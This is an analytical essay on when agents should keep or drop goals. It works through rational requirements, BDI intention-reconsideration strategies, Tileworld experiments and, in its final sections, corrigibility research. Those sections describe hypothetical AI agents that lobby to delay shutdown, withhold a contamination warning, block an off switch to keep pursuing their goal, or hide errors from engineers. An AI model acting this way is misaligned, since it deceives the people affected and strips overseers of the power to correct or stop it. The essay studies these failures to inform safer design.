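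If the requirement has wide scope, it forbids the ruler only from combining three things: intending to stay in power, believing that this depends on his intending to kill his rival, and not intending to kill him. He can comply by intending to kill his rival, dropping his intention to stay in power, or revising his belief.

A wide-scope requirement supports what Southan says about Ronya. On Monday evening she intends to eat cake when someone offers it, and she knows that she will do so on Tuesday only if she keeps that intention. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to intend to keep it, but she can satisfy a wide-scope one by dropping the goal instead.

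The wide-scope requirement is less helpful to Marian, because she doesn't drop her aim on the first day. She still intends to finish the wall and believes she will finish only if she presses the button, but she doesn't intend to press it. The requirement forbids that combination, and she violates it at least from the time she decides not to press until the aim disappears overnight. She could have complied by giving up the aim as soon as she made that decision. So on the wide-scope view, Southan, Ward and Semler are right about an agent that abandons its goal, but the delay objection succeeds against one that keeps its goal and knowingly lets it lapse.

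A common objection to wide-scope requirements is that the ways of complying don't seem equally rational. Marian could make her attitudes coherent by persuading herself that the button makes no difference, but that seems worse than pressing it or giving up the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving up an end may seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. Similarly, we wouldn't praise a driver who leaves the motorway for obeying its speed limit, but she doesn't break the limit by leaving. The objection may show that Ronya deserves no credit for being coherent, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to drop her goal. That would take a further requirement to keep one's ends.

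Some philosophers believe that rationality requires us not to reconsider an intention without good reason. Tenenbaum argues that no such requirement is basic. As Paul (2023) explains his view in *Rational powers and inaction*, an agent may reconsider her intentions, or even shuffle them arbitrarily, as long as she doesn't do it so much that she fails to achieve her ends. Paul, who is inclined to believe in requirements of persistence, asks how people are supposed to avoid doing it too much. Someone who allows herself an occasional lapse often ends up with many. The best way to succeed may be to treat every lapse as a problem, even if that rule is stricter than we can justify in any single case.

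Suppose Marian drops every aim after one day and fills her house with half-painted walls. If she also wants to live in a finished house, we can criticise her for neglecting the means to that goal, and Paul's strict rule would help her. But if she has no such lasting goal, the rule does not benefit her, because its justification is that it helps people get what they want. We could then call her irrational only if persistence mattered for its own sake.

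A wide-scope requirement also leaves no choice to an agent that can't change its ends. If the ruler can't give up either his intention or his belief, he can comply only by intending the killing. If we ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what we ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing after all. By the same reasoning, a robot that had a fixed intention to fill the reservoir, and knew that this required pumping, ought to intend to pump even after the evacuation.

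One could reject the principle about necessary means. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggests instead that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. An agent that can't revise an end isn't governing itself in that respect, so it has no such reason to be coherent, and there is no reason to pass on to the means. Bratman acknowledges a difficulty when someone doesn't know that her end is fixed. If she reflects carefully and then decides on the means, she does seem to be governing herself.

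### Giving later selves a say

The expected-utility formula contains a single utility function, but an agent whose goal changes has different functions at different times. The usual calculation uses the one she has when she chooses. Some philosophers think she should also give some weight to what she will want later.

To see how this could work, ignore the rain and suppose that Marian's present self values a blue wall at 1 and an unfinished wall with a free second day at 0.2. If she presses the button, her later self will still want the wall but will mind the work, and will value that day at 0.7. If she doesn't, her later self will value the free day at 1. Let $w$ be the weight she gives her present self, and $1-w$ the weight she gives whichever later self will exist. Then

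$$V(\text{press}) = w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 + 0.3w$$

$$V(\text{don't press}) = 0.2w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.8w$$

She should press if $w$ is above about 0.27. With $w$ = 1, she judges by her present goal alone, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. With $w$ = 0, she prefers to become whichever self will be easier to please.

The calculation assumes that we can compare one self's utilities with another's, and the axioms don't tell us how. If we multiply the later selves' utilities by ten, their preferences stay the same, but Marian should press only if $w$ is above about 0.79. We also have to decide how strongly each self cares, in addition to how much weight to give it.

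Giving weight to later selves' preferences also does not favour good changes of goal over bad ones. If Gandhi takes the pill, his later self will be glad to kill, and on this view that gladness counts in favour of taking it. An agent that gave its later selves enough weight might swap a worthwhile goal for a worthless one.

### Dropping the goal in an empty town

Suppose the litre-counting robot had to renew its utility function every night, as Marian has to press her button. Under expected-utility theory, it would be irrational for the robot to let the function lapse, unless renewing it would lose at least as many litres as it saved.

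Imagine a different robot that intends to keep the reservoir full, but has no preference between futures in which it has this intention and futures in which it doesn't. Under a wide-scope requirement, this robot may either give up its intention after the evacuation or go on pumping for the empty town. It would also have been permitted to give up the intention during a drought, with 5,000 thirsty people in the town, because the permission doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the water.

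The evacuation can count in favour of stopping only if the robot can revise its ends for reasons. Southan, Ward and Semler deliberately leave out this kind of rationality. Their opponents usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which rules out assuming that an intelligent machine will have good reasons for its goals. And if a machine did revise its ends for reasons, it would be easy to show that it might give one up.

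## How should an agent with limited resources treat a goal that may have lost its point?

In the earlier sections, the litre-counting robot compares pumping with stopping, and Marian compares pressing her button with leaving it alone. The calculations treat these comparisons as taking no time or electricity. A real agent that stops to ask whether its goal still has a point uses time it could have spent pursuing the goal. It can therefore be rational for such an agent not to ask, and to carry on with a goal that has in fact lost its point.

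### Why an ideal agent can reconsider all the time

Schut and Wooldridge (2002) note in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* that classical decision theory seems to assume an agent with unlimited time, unlimited computing power and access to all the information it needs. Such an agent loses nothing by reconsidering its goals every second.

To see why, take the robot that fills the reservoir only to supply the residents, and let $q$ be the probability that they have left for good. Suppose that filling the reservoir for an empty town loses 40 compared with stopping, and that stopping while people still need the water loses 100 compared with filling. If the robot has to choose without checking, its expected loss is $40q$ if it fills and $100(1-q)$ if it stops. If it can first make a free and reliable check, it will choose correctly and lose nothing. So the check never makes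 the robot worse off, and it helps unless the robot was already certain.

A real robot uses time and energy to check whether its goal still has a point. In the 1960s I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. This keeps the expected-utility formula and treats thinking as another act with consequences. Herbert Simon had already argued that people and animals, with their limited information and computing capacity, settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

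Millgram (2019) goes further in *Bounded Agency*. He thinks almost nobody meets the conditions for having a utility function, so people often have no ideal answer for a shortcut to approximate. He may well be right about people, but we gave the robot a utility function, so we can at least ask how much expected utility it loses by using a given shortcut.

### Intentions that resist reconsideration

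In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman summarises a theory from his 1987 book. He asks why we form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and we may have little of it when we have to act. The other is that we need to coordinate with other people and with our own later activities.

His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has formed it, he needs to work out how to get to the airport. He is also planning to see an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a taxi with a bus. Because he already has these plans, he knows which question to think about and has fewer answers to consider.

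Intentions could not serve their purpose if an agent kept reconsidering them. Bratman therefore holds that an agent treats an intention as settled and normally does not reconsider it unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then. He disagrees with Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable now, which has no authority if the agent turns out to be wrong about the situation.

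Some news requires an agent to reconsider. If I come to believe that I can't do what I intend, I can't rationally go on intending it. Other news only gives me some reason to think again. Suppose I choose the theatre over a piano concert, then arrive to find that the tickets cost more than I expected. Bratman asks whether I would change my mind if I reconsidered, and if so, whether the benefit would outweigh the trouble of reconsidering. That trouble can be substantial, because other plans come to depend on an intention. I may have booked a table near the theatre and arranged to meet someone there.

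It can therefore be reasonable for me to go to the theatre even though I would reasonably have chosen the concert if deciding from scratch. I stick with the theatre to avoid the effort of reopening the question now. I am not honouring a sunk cost, because I can still avoid that effort.

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. As Cariani describes it in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent has beliefs, desires, a library of plans it knows, and a set of intentions organised into plans. By default, a filter removes any option incompatible with those intentions, and the agent doesn't consider it further. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some incompatible options through.

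Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite artist announces a show near home on the same date. The override lets you consider the show even though it conflicts with the trip, but you may still decide on New York.

The override has to take less effort than deliberation, because otherwise the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani points out that it also can't perfectly predict what the agent would decide, since deliberation would then be redundant. An agent with this design will therefore sometimes reconsider without changing its mind, and sometimes carry on when reconsidering would have changed it.

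Bratman, Israel and Pollack did not specify what should trigger the override. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a prospect incompatible with its plan is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. The reservoir robot might use a meter on the pipe into town, which is easy to read. If no water flows for a whole day, the robot has a reason to find out why. But the robot has to monitor what its plan is achieving as well as look out for attractive alternatives, because the evacuation makes filling the reservoir less useful without increasing the electricity saved by switching off the pump.

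### Conditions for giving up a goal

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque also tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal, using a formal logic of belief, goals and action. An agent keeps what they call a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a weaker, relativised form, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes that some other condition, such as its reason for having the goal, no longer holds.

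Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, and define three strategies for keeping them:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also gives up an intention if it believes that success is no longer possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals.

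The table applies these strategies, and the relativised one, to a robot that intends to fill the reservoir in order to supply the residents. In each column, the robot knows the fact at the top.

| Strategy | Reservoir full | River dry for good | Town evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| Single-minded | Stops | Stops | Carries on |
| Relativised to people living in the town | Stops | Stops | Stops |
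| Open-minded | Stops | Stops | Stops if filling the reservoir is no longer one of its goals |

(The open-minded robot stops when the river is dry because, for Rao and Georgeff, an agent can only have a goal that it believes it can achieve.)

Blind commitment is an odd strategy. Rao and Georgeff prove that if no intention lasts forever, a blindly committed agent will always end up believing that it has succeeded. A blindly committed robot beside a dry river would therefore have to form a false belief about the water level, or break the assumption by pumping forever.

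A single-minded robot would keep filling the reservoir after the evacuation because it still can. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a robot could give up the goal of supplying the town and still keep filling the reservoir, because it would not reconsider its commitment to that means.

The relativised and open-minded strategies do better when the robot had its own reason for filling the reservoir. They don't help with the litre-counting robot, because the engineers' reason for choosing litres was never one of the robot's conditions for keeping its goal.

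All of these strategies depend on what the agent believes. Even a robot with a perfectly chosen condition will carry on if it has not found out that the town is empty, and the strategies do not specify how often it should check.

### When is a check worth making?

Suppose that looking costs 1. The robot that fills the reservoir without looking has an expected loss of $40q$, whereas looking costs it 1 whatever it finds. Looking is therefore better than carrying on only if

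$$40q > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.025$$

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the town is empty, carrying on without checking loses 0.4 on average, so the robot should carry on. If the chance is 10 per cent, carrying on loses 4 on average, so the robot should check.

The robot also has no reason to look if it is nearly certain that everyone has gone. Stopping without looking loses $100(1-q)$, which is less than 1 once $q$ is above 0.99. So the robot should look only when $q$ is between 0.025 and 0.99.

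The lower threshold rises if the check is unreliable. A check that misses half of all evacuations saves half as much, so $q$ has to be above 0.05. False alarms matter too. Suppose the check always detects an evacuation, but in an inhabited town it wrongly reports one 1 per cent of the time, and the robot then stops and loses 100. The robot gains by checking only if

$$40q - 100 \times 0.01 \times (1-q) - 1 > 0$$

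which requires $q$ to be above about 0.049. The robot almost doubles the threshold by using a check that is wrong about an inhabited town only once in a hundred times.

Bratman points out that plans are entangled, so reconsidering one can involve a greater loss than looking alone. If the robot has to suspend a pumping schedule and rearrange a tanker crew's work while it finds out about the town, the loss from checking might be 10 instead of 1. Then it should carry on without checking unless the chance of an empty town is above 25 per cent. If the chance is one in five, looking would lose more than it saved, even though an observer might find it absurd that the robot hasn't looked.

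A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. The litre-counting robot will go on pumping whatever it finds, so it should not give up even a drop of water to find out whether anyone is left in the town. An operator who sees that a robot never checks on the town can't tell whether it judges that checking would take too many resources or has no use for the result.

### Deciding whether to deliberate

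The robot needs an estimate of $q$ to know whether to check, and making one also takes effort. Suppose that $q$ is 0.01 on half of all mornings and 0.05 on the other half, and the robot can't tell which kind it is without studying its records. If it never checks, it loses 0.4 on the first kind of morning and 2 on the second, or 1.2 on average. If it always checks, it loses 1. If it studies the records first and checks only when $q$ is 0.05, it loses 0.4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.7, plus whatever it loses by studying the records.

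So the robot should study the records if it loses less than 0.3 by doing so. But it might not know how much it would lose, and it could use some resources to find out. It could then wonder whether finding out was worth those resources. If the robot had to justify every piece of thinking by first thinking about whether to do it, it would never begin.

Bratman argues that agents mostly do not deliberate about whether to reconsider, since anyone who did so regularly would get "hopelessly tangled up". We rely instead on habits, including habits about what we notice and what strikes us as a problem. A night watchman, for example, has learned to ignore the boiler and to get up when he hears glass break, without calculating the value of investigating each noise.

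Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald ended the regress differently, by having the agent make a rough calculation and then act on it. Schut and Wooldridge explain in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* that the agent always has a default action, such as the next step of its plan. It estimates how much thinking might improve on that action, then subtracts what it would lose by the delay. If the result is positive, it thinks; otherwise it performs the default action. To keep the estimate manageable, the agent considers only one step of thinking at a time and assumes that it will act immediately afterwards.

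A rough calculation that looks one step ahead shortens the regress but doesn't justify the last step, because the agent doesn't work out whether the calculation was worth making or whether looking one step ahead was enough. The designer must have found that the method works well in the agent's surroundings, or the agent must have learned this from experience.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

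To study how often an agent should reconsider its goal, researchers have run simulations in Tileworld, which Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A single agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear as it moves, so the agent may be heading for a hole that no longer exists. Several researchers have used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole.

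In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended these experiments in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and could build stockpiles of tiles. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 time units, where one unit is the time the agent takes to move one step. She measured effectiveness by a standardised version of the agent's score.

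Agents that were more committed to their plans tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was not enormous, but it was statistically significant except in the worlds that changed slowest and fastest. The gap widened and then narrowed as the world changed faster, but it never reversed.

Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a faster world, new options come up more often, so an agent that stops to consider each one wastes more time. But the agent also completes fewer tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. The narrowing in the fastest world may also be partly an effect of the measurement, because both agents did very badly there, which left little room for a difference.

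Schut and Wooldridge used the simpler version on a grid 20 squares wide. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time between 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score. Their bold agent never replanned on the way to a hole, and their cautious agent replanned before every step.

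When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it when the rate of change reached about 28. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most because it made a new plan after every move.

An ideal agent can't lose by reconsidering when planning takes no time, so it is surprising that the bold agent ever won under that condition. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick to a plan in a world that seldom changes. A possible explanation is that reconsidering can hurt an agent that does it badly. Their agents always headed for the nearest hole and never planned a route through several. The cautious agent applied this crude rule again each time it reconsidered, and it may have wasted steps by switching holes.

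They also built an adaptive agent that used Russell and Wefald's approach to decide when to reconsider its goal. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the estimated number of holes that had appeared since it last reconsidered. If the result was smaller than the distance to the hole it was heading for, it reconsidered. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, the result is 5, so the agent would reconsider a hole 12 steps away but keep heading for one 3 steps away.

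When planning took no time, this agent outperformed both others at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it did about as well as the bold agent while moving much less. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, which Schut and Wooldridge attribute to the world having more time to change while the agent plans. This seems to contradict the reservoir calculation, in which a more expensive check is worth making less often. But the agent's rule has no term for planning time, so we can't conclude that an agent ought to reconsider more often when doing so takes longer.

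None of these comparisons shows how far the agents fell short of the ideal. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out by computing the best action for every state of the simplified world. Each square may or may not contain a hole, and the agent may be on any square, so an $n$ by $n$ grid has $n^2 \times 2^{n^2}$ states. That is 1,048,576 for a grid four squares wide and about $10^{32}$ for one ten squares wide. They judged that direct calculation becomes impractical beyond a width of four or five.

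For larger grids they had to approximate the ideal solution, for instance by having the agent consider only the few nearest holes. On a grid seven squares wide, these approximations did better than an agent that formed intentions and reconsidered them from time to time, but on a grid twenty squares wide, the agent with intentions did better. So the case for commitment is strongest where the world is too complicated for an agent to come close to the ideal calculation.

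The benefit of planning also depends on the world being fairly orderly. Millgram, drawing on an observation by Candace Vogler, notes that planning suits people with some money in reserve, whose neighbours and institutions also keep to their plans. Someone so poor that every small unexpected expense upsets her plans gains little from making them. In Tileworld, the agent's overall aim also never changed. It could discover that a particular hole was no longer worth walking to, but it never had to consider whether scoring points was worthwhile.

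### A good policy can produce a pointless act

Let us return to the robot that fills the reservoir to supply the residents. Suppose that each night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone will leave for good, that each day of filling for an empty town loses 40, and that a check costs 1. The robot checks on the first morning of every cycle of $T$ days. Its expected loss per day is then approximately

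$$\frac{1}{T} + 0.02(T-1)$$

The first term is the loss from checking, and the second is the loss from filling the reservoir after an evacuation the robot hasn't yet discovered.

| Days between checks | Cost of checking | Loss from pointless filling | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.263 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.580 | 0.613 |

Checking once a week is the best policy, even though the chance that the residents have left since the last check is then only about 0.007, below the earlier threshold of 0.025. That threshold was for a single decision with 40 at stake, whereas now an undiscovered evacuation loses 40 every day until the next check.

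If the residents leave on the night after a check, the robot will fill the reservoir for six days with nobody to drink from it, and lose 240. Its reasoning is still sound, because on each of those days it has good grounds for thinking the town is inhabited. The operators can regret the six days, but the loss gives them no reason to change the policy.

A robot that has received a sign of change is harder to judge. Suppose the meter on the pipe into town has shown no flow since morning. The robot habitually ignores a single dry morning, because the cause has nearly always been a stuck valve. Today the cause is the evacuation. If the robot had stopped to think, it would have noticed that the road was also full of departing buses and checked.

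On Bratman's view, the robot may still have acted reasonably. He judges an agent's habits of reconsidering intentions by how well they can be expected to serve its desires in the long run. If a habit is good enough by that measure, it is reasonable for the agent to follow it and not reconsider. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable to act on it.

This may excuse too much. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would follow a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good. Likewise, good habits would hardly excuse a robot that had noticed the buses and understood what they meant. To avoid this problem, Bratman applies his account only to cases in which the agent doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider.

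He also suggests that someone designing an artificial planner may not need the restriction. This seems plausible, since a designer chooses a policy for every situation that a robot will meet, and may do best to build one that always follows the policy. The robot may then do something that a reflective agent in its place would not do, but the designer may reasonably accept this drawback.

Some philosophers would judge the robot only by its present situation. Grčki (2020), in *Planning, Reasons and Rationality over Time*, defends Bratman's view that there are rational requirements on how we act over time against Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view, which denies this. If Hedden is right, the robot's decision last week to fill the reservoir is not itself a reason to fill it today. The robot could still have good reason not to reconsider, because checking would use resources today. The disagreement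 matters more for an agent that could reconsider without using any resources. Bratman's argument from limited resources doesn't give that agent a reason to stick to its plan either, though the agent may still need to coordinate with others.

### Throwing away part of a goal

Limits on memory can affect an agent's final goal as well as its plans. Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may have reason to discard part of its goal if storing that part takes too much memory relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference.

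The robot that counts litres only while somebody lives in the town has to keep the condition about residents in memory and check it whenever it makes a plan. Suppose this lowers its utility by 1 unit over its working life. Suppose also that the town has a 0.005 chance of ever emptying, and that the robot would then lose 40 units without the condition. Keeping the condition prevents an expected loss of 0.2 units but uses up 1, so the robot does better, by its present utility function, to delete it.

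The robot has now turned itself into the litre-counter. If the town does empty, the robot will keep pumping, and expected-utility theory won't count that as irrational. This time the condition that gave the litres their point was part of the robot's own goal rather than its engineers', and the robot deleted it to save memory.

The robot might prevent this by replacing the condition with a short instruction to consult its engineers if no water flows into the town for a week. If the instruction works as well as the full condition and storing it lowers utility by 0.1, it is worth keeping because it saves 0.2.

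### Mistakes that build up

An agent with limited resources can also misjudge the effects of editing itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that their realistic agent would keep acting well by its original utility function, but they assumed that it started with an optimal policy. An agent that can't work out an optimal policy has no such guarantee.

Suppose our robot repeatedly shortens its utility function to save memory, and accepts each new version that ranks 99 per cent of choices the same way as the previous one. If the differences never cancel out, the latest version will match the original on about 90 per cent of choices after 10 edits, since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.90. After 100 edits it will match on only about 37 per cent, even though every edit passed the robot's test.

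The robot could avoid this by comparing every new version with the original instead of the last one, and rejecting any that differed from the original on more than 1 per cent of choices. But it would have to keep a copy of the original, which takes up the memory it was trying to save. It might keep the copy in cheap, slow storage and consult it only when about to edit itself.

Accumulated mistakes could lead the robot to stop pumping for an empty town, but they could as easily lead it to stop pumping for an inhabited one. In either case, the robot would stop because it had lost track of its goal, not because it had discovered that the goal lacked a point.

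Tests of "goal drift" in AI agents built on language models need careful reading for a similar reason. Researchers give an agent an objective in its instructions and measure whether it still pursues that objective after working for a long time, or when something in its surroundings pulls it towards another. The assigned objective may not be one of the agent's own final goals. If an agent was told to keep a reservoir full and stopped after reading an evacuation notice, a simple measure of drift would count this as a failure, though the people who wrote the instructions might be glad it stopped.

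## Can an objective be written so that the agent stops when its point is gone?

The litre-counting robot pumps for an empty town because its utility function doesn't include the people the water was for. Its engineers could have written a function that values stored water only while residents need it, which expected-utility theory allows.

### Writing the reason into the function

A robot with this conditional function stops after the evacuation if running the pump has even a slight disutility. But the engineers must foresee every way the goal could lose its point. If they write the condition as "while somebody lives in the town", the robot will keep filling the reservoir even after a new pipeline starts supplying the town from elsewhere, or when the residents want the reservoir empty so that builders can repair the dam. The engineers can add an exception for each case they foresee. A broader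 condition, such as "while residents need water", covers more cases but is harder to apply. If a caretaker stays behind and has his own well, the robot needs some way to decide whether he counts as a resident who needs water.

A condition also gives the robot an incentive to influence whether the condition holds. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Its utility rises by 2 for each petrol car and by 1 for each electric car, until the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button. After that, each petrol car lowers its utility by 2. The agent switches to electric cars when the button is pressed, but before then it can divert a tenth of its production into lobbying to delay the press. In the simulations, it lobbied whenever it had any power to do so.

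The robot with the conditional function has the same incentive. Suppose its sensors are the first to detect that the ground under the town is contaminated. If it reports this, everyone will leave and tomorrow's pumping will be worth nothing, but if it doesn't, it can expect 900,000 useful litres tomorrow. The engineers added the condition so that the robot would stop when the water was useless, but the condition also gives the robot a reason to withhold the warning so that people stay in a contaminated town.

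They could remove this reason by also giving the robot 900,000 for each day that the town is empty and the pump is off. But the amount has to be exact. With 1,000,000, the robot would gain by frightening the residents away. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the button press from 1 to 2, the lobbying stopped, and when he raised it further, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. The right amount may also change next month, when the river is low and the robot expects to store less.

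### Asking someone who knows

Engineers could give the robot the goal of doing what its operators want, and leave it unsure what that is, instead of listing exceptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses such a robot. It can act at once, bypassing its overseer, or switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the overseer to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the overseer's utility, which only the overseer knows.

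Suppose the robot knows that the town is empty but not whether the operators still want the reservoir full. They may want the water for fighting forest fires, in which case filling is worth +10. Or they may fear that a full reservoir will flood the camp downstream, in which case filling is worth −10. The robot gives the first possibility a probability of 0.6, so

$$EU(\text{fill}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

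$$EU(\text{stop}) = 0$$

$$EU(\text{ask}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Asking is best because the overseer will allow the filling if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Even if the robot could disable its off switch, it would leave the switch alone, because being switched off would spare it a loss of 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the overseer always chooses rationally, asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer that filling is good.

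| Probability that filling is good | Fill at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the robot is certain that filling is good, it gains nothing by asking, so it should fill at once if asking loses even 0.01 in time. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to filling being good, a loss of 0.2 is enough to make filling at once the better choice.

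The result also depends on how reliable the overseer is. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever choice is right, and let $p$ be the probability that filling is good. Then asking is worth $10p - 10e$ and filling at once is worth $20p - 10$. When $p$ is above one-half, asking is better only if

$$e < 1 - p$$

So the robot should defer only if the overseer is less likely to be wrong about the water than the robot would be by going ahead. At $p$ = 0.6 she can be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time, but at $p$ = 0.99 she has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer him an off switch. (Their own model of human error is a little kinder, because the overseer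 makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

Engineers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its operators want can't choose a sensible plan to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty loses the operators more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot already wants to maximise the overseer's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to ensure this.

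### When the robot has finished learning

The robot in the example defers because the overseer knows something it doesn't. *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that such a robot would do even better by finding out what the overseer knows and then acting for itself.

Suppose that filling turns out to be bad. A robot that has been switched off achieves nothing, but one that is still running could take water to the camp by tanker, which is worth 3. So the robot might block its off switch, study the operators until it is sure what they want, and then do whatever is best:

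$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 3 = 7.2$$

This is better than the 6 it gets by asking, as long as the study reduces its payoff by less than 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the overseer's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective, and they say that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

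If the robot's model of what people want is right, the operators have little to complain about, because the 7.2 is measured by their own utility. Suppose instead that the engineers allowed for only two possibilities. Either the operators want a full reservoir no matter what, or they want a full reservoir without using grid electricity. In fact, they want the reservoir empty because they are worried about the camp. When they reach for the off switch, the robot infers that they object to the grid electricity, so it connects the pump to solar panels and keeps pumping. It will learn nothing from further attempts to switch it off, because its model allows for no other explanation.

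The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten 2022) illustrates the same mistake with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and may ask us, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

A robot can stop deferring before it finishes learning. If it can predict at noon that by evening it will know what to do, and will then do better than the operators could, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

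If the engineers tried to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can never learn what people want by watching them, it would also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch. With no way to resolve its uncertainty, the robot would average over the possibilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, filling is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot would fill the reservoir. It would behave exactly like a robot with a fixed utility function that values filling at 2.

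A robot that had learned exactly what people want could still need them for facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an overseer may know that a plan would be disastrous when a robot that shares her values does not. But the robot has this reason to defer only until it expects to know the facts as well as she does. *Problem of fully updated deference* concedes that if we could write a model that was certain to lead the robot to the right conclusion, we could let the robot learn and then act freely. We want the off switch in case the model we wrote is wrong.

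### New beliefs and new goals

When the uncertain robot learns that the operators want the reservoir empty, it keeps its goal of doing what the operators want. Its behavior changes because it has revised a belief about what that goal requires.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes two ways to model an agent that learns its values. The first is a single agent that assigns probabilities to different sets of values and updates those probabilities on new information. The second is a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose the next agent's values. The behaviour may look the same in both models, but only the second involves a change of goal from one agent to the next. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about standard learning algorithms. Such an algorithm responds differently to the same situation as it learns, but it always uses the same rule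 to select an action from everything it has observed so far.

We can usually tell the two kinds of revision apart by checking whether the agent would have favoured the change beforehand. The uncertain robot expects 6 from asking and 2 from filling immediately, so it prefers to ask, even though the answer may be that it should stop. The litre-counter would refuse to switch to a function that counts residents supplied.

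The distinction matters because an uncertain robot can revise only the beliefs that its engineers left open. If they failed to include the possibility that people want the reservoir empty, no evidence will lead the robot to it. The engineers then have to change the goal itself, and the robot may resist this just as the litre-counter would.

### Why a fixed objective resists correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it by changing its goals or turning it off. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function usually isn't corrigible, because it will usually score higher on that function if it keeps running and keeps its goal. Telling the agent that the function was a mistake doesn't help, and may even give it a reason to hide the mistake from its engineers so that they don't fix it.

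Adding penalties to the utility function isn't a promising remedy either. A robot that loses utility for deceiving its engineers still benefits when they are misinformed, so it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that don't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer a system that never looks for such workarounds.

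To make the problem manageable, they study a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should neither cause nor prevent the press. Any new machines the agent builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. They assume that the programmers can write one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. If the agent uses $U_N$ until someone presses the button and $U_S$ afterwards, it will have a reason to cause or prevent the press, depending on which gives more utility, as Holtman's car factory does.

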